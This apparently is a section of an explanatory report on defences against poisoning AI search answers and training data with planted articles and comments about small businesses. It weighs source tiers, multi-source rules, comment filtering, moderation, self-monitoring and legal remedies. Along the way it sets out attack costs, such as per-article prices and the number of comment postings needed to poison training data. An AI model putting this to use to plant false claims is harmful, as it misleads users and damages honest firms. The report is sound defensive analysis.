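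We can't learn much about roofers from this evidence. Lists by brands and vendors appeared on 46.2% of Indig's results pages for business software, compared with 6.2% for travel and 3.3% for food. Nobody seems to have measured whether the new rules made a single planted page about a local firm less likely to work.

### Trusting some sources more than others

An AI system can give more weight to some kinds of source than to others. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told 北京青年报 that DeepSeek's top tier consists of government sites, brands' registered official websites, reports from authoritative institutions and central state media. Local and trade media with a news licence can serve as supporting sources. Self-publishing accounts without a licence count as high-risk, and a commercial claim that rests on them alone gets extra scrutiny.

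Source weighting makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It would help an honest roofer, since his registered website would be in the top tier and a rival's anonymous posts in the bottom one. The seller of an invented wristband could also register a website, but would presumably have to give a name. However, the roofer's rival can move up a tier by paying for placements on news sites, as Chinese agencies already do for their clients.

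There is a little evidence that source tiers work. In Liu and colleagues' week-long test, DeepSeek cited none of the user-posted articles, while most of the other tools cited at least one. Source tiers could explain this result, but so could a search index that doesn't cover those sites.

Some Chinese journalists and academics want the authorities to go further and issue a whitelist of approved sources for AI models to prefer. The press has a commercial interest in this. Wang Sheng of the People's Daily's website told the newspaper that the March exposure was good news for the media, which could rely less on advertising and more on being a trusted source. A whitelist would be hard for a small-budget actor to get around, but it would be just as hard for a residents' group with a true complaint about a local official.

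### Requiring several sources, or declining to answer

A stricter rule is to repeat a claim only when several independent pages support it. At about $7 an article, raising the requirement from one page to four costs a rival another $21. Other people have already written thousands of pages about a national chain, but a roofer who opened last month can't make strangers write about him and may have no honest way to meet the requirement. When Luo and Chen tested a four-page rule, it discarded most of the genuine recommendations as well as most of the fakes.

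Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology recommends such checks for medicine, finance, public safety and major purchases. They would exclude less information in those areas, at least for common medicines and investments, because plenty of good sources exist. Requiring them for a village restaurant would remove much of what an AI system could say about it.

The system could also decline to answer when it finds too little. This is the better choice when:

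P(false) × harm of a false answer > (1 − P(false)) × benefit of a true answer

If 2% of the answers based on a single page are false, declining to give them is better only when a false answer does more than 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 times as much harm as a true one does good. That is unlikely for a restaurant's opening hours, but quite possible for whether a supplement is safe for a child. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, declining would have been right every time because every planted page was false. On the real web, most pages about an unknown roofer are probably honest.

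Declining to give a claim also harms the honest firms left out. A less harmful option is for the AI system to give the claim and say plainly that it comes from one blog post. This does little harm to an honest roofer and gives the reader a reason for doubt without opening the source.

General warnings are less precise. When Ray asked about the best search-marketing experts, an AI Overview included a warning that the industry was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". Such a warning makes even good newcomers look doubtful.

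### Cleaning the training data

Graf and colleagues propose, but did not test, three ways to keep planted comments out of training data. A developer could separate comments from a page's main text, then delete them or filter them more strictly. It could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. It could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag those where new comments have appeared.

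Their own figures allow a rough estimate of the first proposal's effect. Getting 250 comments to survive now takes about 6,300 postings. If a new filter caught nine in ten of the comments that currently get through, it would take about 63,000. At 10 cents for each new account, the cost would rise from $630 to $6,300. An actor with a small budget could still afford that, but would have little reason to pay it when a page for the search route costs much less.

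The developer pays for the extra processing, and others lose useful information. Comments contain details that nobody has written up as an article, such as which roofer came back to fix a leak. Deleting them all would leave future models with even less prior knowledge of small firms. The third proposal has a similar problem, because honest comments also appear between crawls. It would work better against the same text appearing on thousands of pages at once.

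Open projects may benefit most from these defences. Graf and colleagues note that such projects publish their sources and filters, which lets an attacker practise against them. None of the three proposals would stop a rival who publishes invented complaints as the main text of his own website.

### What host sites can do

WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found comments. All three of their automated posting methods worked on test copies of WordPress with default settings, which allowed anonymous comments. Stricter defaults could therefore block such posting on a large part of the web at once. The researchers suggest requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and flagging repetitive comments.

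Requiring an account raises a manipulator's costs by only about 10 cents per account. Limits on posting speed and repetition matter more to someone who needs thousands of postings, but they won't stop someone who needs only one comment in a popular thread. To stop that comment, a site needs moderators, as Reddit has.

Volunteers do much of that work. Koebler reports that the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormones. In their announcement, they wrote that companies posting for AI search, along with a surge in AI use and in interest in peptides, had put "serious pressure on content quality". Wikipedia's limits on editing don't protect a roofer who has no article there.

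A site can also keep its comments out of AI answers without deleting them. Bing and Google both recognize a tag, data-nosnippet, that excludes a marked section of a page from search extracts and AI summaries. A local newspaper could put the tag around its comment section and leave the article available. The newspaper should lose very little by doing this, but Reddit consists almost entirely of user posts and would disappear from the summaries if it did the same.

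### What the target can do

The roofer's first defence is to publish accurate pages before anyone attacks him. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, pages on new websites appeared in answers only if the researchers had submitted them to Google. Submitting a page is free, so an honest owner can do the same. Bing's guidelines advise giving each page a single topic, stating facts directly, using names consistently and putting the essential information near the top.

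He can fill in his licence, insurance, prices and past projects this way, but he can't answer an accusation nobody has made yet. Replying later had mixed results in Makosiewicz's paperweight test, where ChatGPT mostly cited the denials but Gemini and Perplexity often used the false stories.

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI launched a service that gives businesses a more direct way to supply information by claiming a profile and managing their details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. The profile is free, and Dynamic Business' *OpenAI just made it free to claim your business a profile* reports that owners can verify their ownership. But OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may use" the details in its answers. A profile will help correct an old phone number but may do nothing about a false claim of fraud.

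The service also reports how often a business comes up, with figures that include mentions, profile views and clicks (Schwartz, 2026, *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live*). Semrush's *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks* warns that a business's name alone doesn't count as a mention, so an answer that names the roofer only to repeat a complaint might not be counted.

To find out what customers read, he has to ask the questions himself, and more than once:

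chance of seeing a false claim at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of answers that contain the claim and n is the number of times he asks. If the claim appears in 30% of answers, asking once misses it 70% of the time, while asking eight times finds it at least once 94% of the time. If it appears in 5% of answers, asking eight times finds it only about a third of the time. Asking three AI systems eight times each takes about 24 minutes at a minute per question. Google's policies forbid automated queries without permission, including those that check rankings, so he can't simply have a program do the asking there.

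How long a correction takes is hard to predict. It took less than a day for Seer Interactive's staffing figure on Perplexity, and more than 14 months for Wolf River Electric on Google. Publicity seems to help. On February 25, 2026, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described Germain's article as a deliberate fake. By then the BBC story had spread worldwide, and few small businesses, such as roofers, can expect that much attention.

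A correction can also disappear from ChatGPT's answers. In *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, Crowe (2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. A roofer who gets a newspaper to clear his name therefore can't count on ChatGPT continuing to cite the article. The same instability affects a rival's paid articles, which raises costs for both sides.

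The following comparison assumes the rival posts four articles of invented complaints, the roofer checks three AI systems once a month, and an hour of either man's time is worth $40. The hours each man spends are guesses.

| | Rival | Roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3 hours ($120) | 4 hours ($160) |
| Publishing | 4 articles at $7 ($28) | $0 |
| Checking answers for a year | $0 | 5 hours ($200) |
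| Asking for removals and corrections | $0 | 6 hours ($240) |
| Total | $148 | $600 |

On these assumptions, the roofer spends about four times as much as the rival. The gap is much wider across a whole trade, because every firm has to check, even if no one attacks it. If a hundred roofers each spend $200 a year on checking and a rival attacks one of them, together they spend $20,000 to catch a $148 campaign. Few firms will do this, so most of those attacked will probably learn of it from a customer, if at all.

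### Going to law

A legal penalty can cost a manipulator far more than publishing articles does. But someone has to bring the case, and what they must prove varies a lot.

| Legal route | Who can act | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024 | The Federal Trade Commission | A business wrote, bought or sold fake reviews; fines require a knowing violation |
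| US false-advertising law (the Lanham Act) | A business that the advertising harmed | A false or misleading claim in advertising that matters to buyers and cost the business sales or reputation |
| US defamation law | The person or firm described | A false statement of fact that reached other people, fault on the publisher's part and, usually, harm |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone who reports content to a site that hosts it | Where the content is and why it is illegal |
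| EU data protection law | The living person described | Personal data about them is inaccurate |
| China's advertising and unfair-competition laws | Regulators or an injured business | The information is false or misleading |

The American rule on reviews costs the roofer nothing, but he can't sue under it. He depends on the commission to enforce it, and the commission is more likely to pursue a company selling thousands of reviews than one local rival. The rule also covers only reviews and testimonials, so a fake news article about a fraud conviction may fall outside it.

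If he sues the rival himself, he first has to prove who wrote the complaints. He also has to show what the claim cost him, which is hard because homeowners who never call leave no record. Suing the forum is seldom an option, because US law generally protects a website from liability for what its users post. It is less clear how far that protection covers an AI company whose system turns those posts into a new sentence.

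Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. If a suit takes 100 hours at $300 an hour, it costs $30,000. The roofer who loses $43,200 a year to a false claim would need about a 70% chance of recovering all of it to break even. The small restaurant that loses $2,160 has no financial reason to sue. A letter from a lawyer would cost much less and might frighten a rival who had used his own name.

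European law gives a little-known claimant cheaper ways to start a complaint. Under the Digital Services Act, websites that host other people's content must let anyone report illegal material and must explain their decision. The roofer doesn't need a lawyer to send a report, although the site then has to decide which of two strangers is telling the truth. Data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. This may help a roofer who trades under his own name, but a company doesn't have this right.

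China has the most direct campaign against the trade. Its internet regulator made "AI data poisoning" a priority target in a 2026 crackdown on abuses of AI, 北京青年报 reports. Zhang Dezhi told the newspaper that existing laws already cover false advertising, hidden advertising and malicious attacks on a competitor's reputation. Fu Zhong, the former prosecutor, thinks that the legal test is simply whether the information is untrue, and that false praise can break the law as well as false criticism.

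Even so, Fu says there have been few cases. He blames local officials' limited experience with the subject and the need to understand law, publicity and AI platforms together. Responsibility is also easy to pass on. A brand can blame its agency, the agency can call its work content optimization, and the AI company can say it only collected what was online.

Lian also sees a problem with evidence. A single planted article can look like ordinary promotion, and its purpose may be clear only when an investigator compares it with the others. The AI system may also give a false answer one day and a correct one the next. A roofer who finds a false answer therefore needs to save its full text, his exact question, the date and the linked pages immediately, because he may not be able to reproduce the answer for a regulator or a court.
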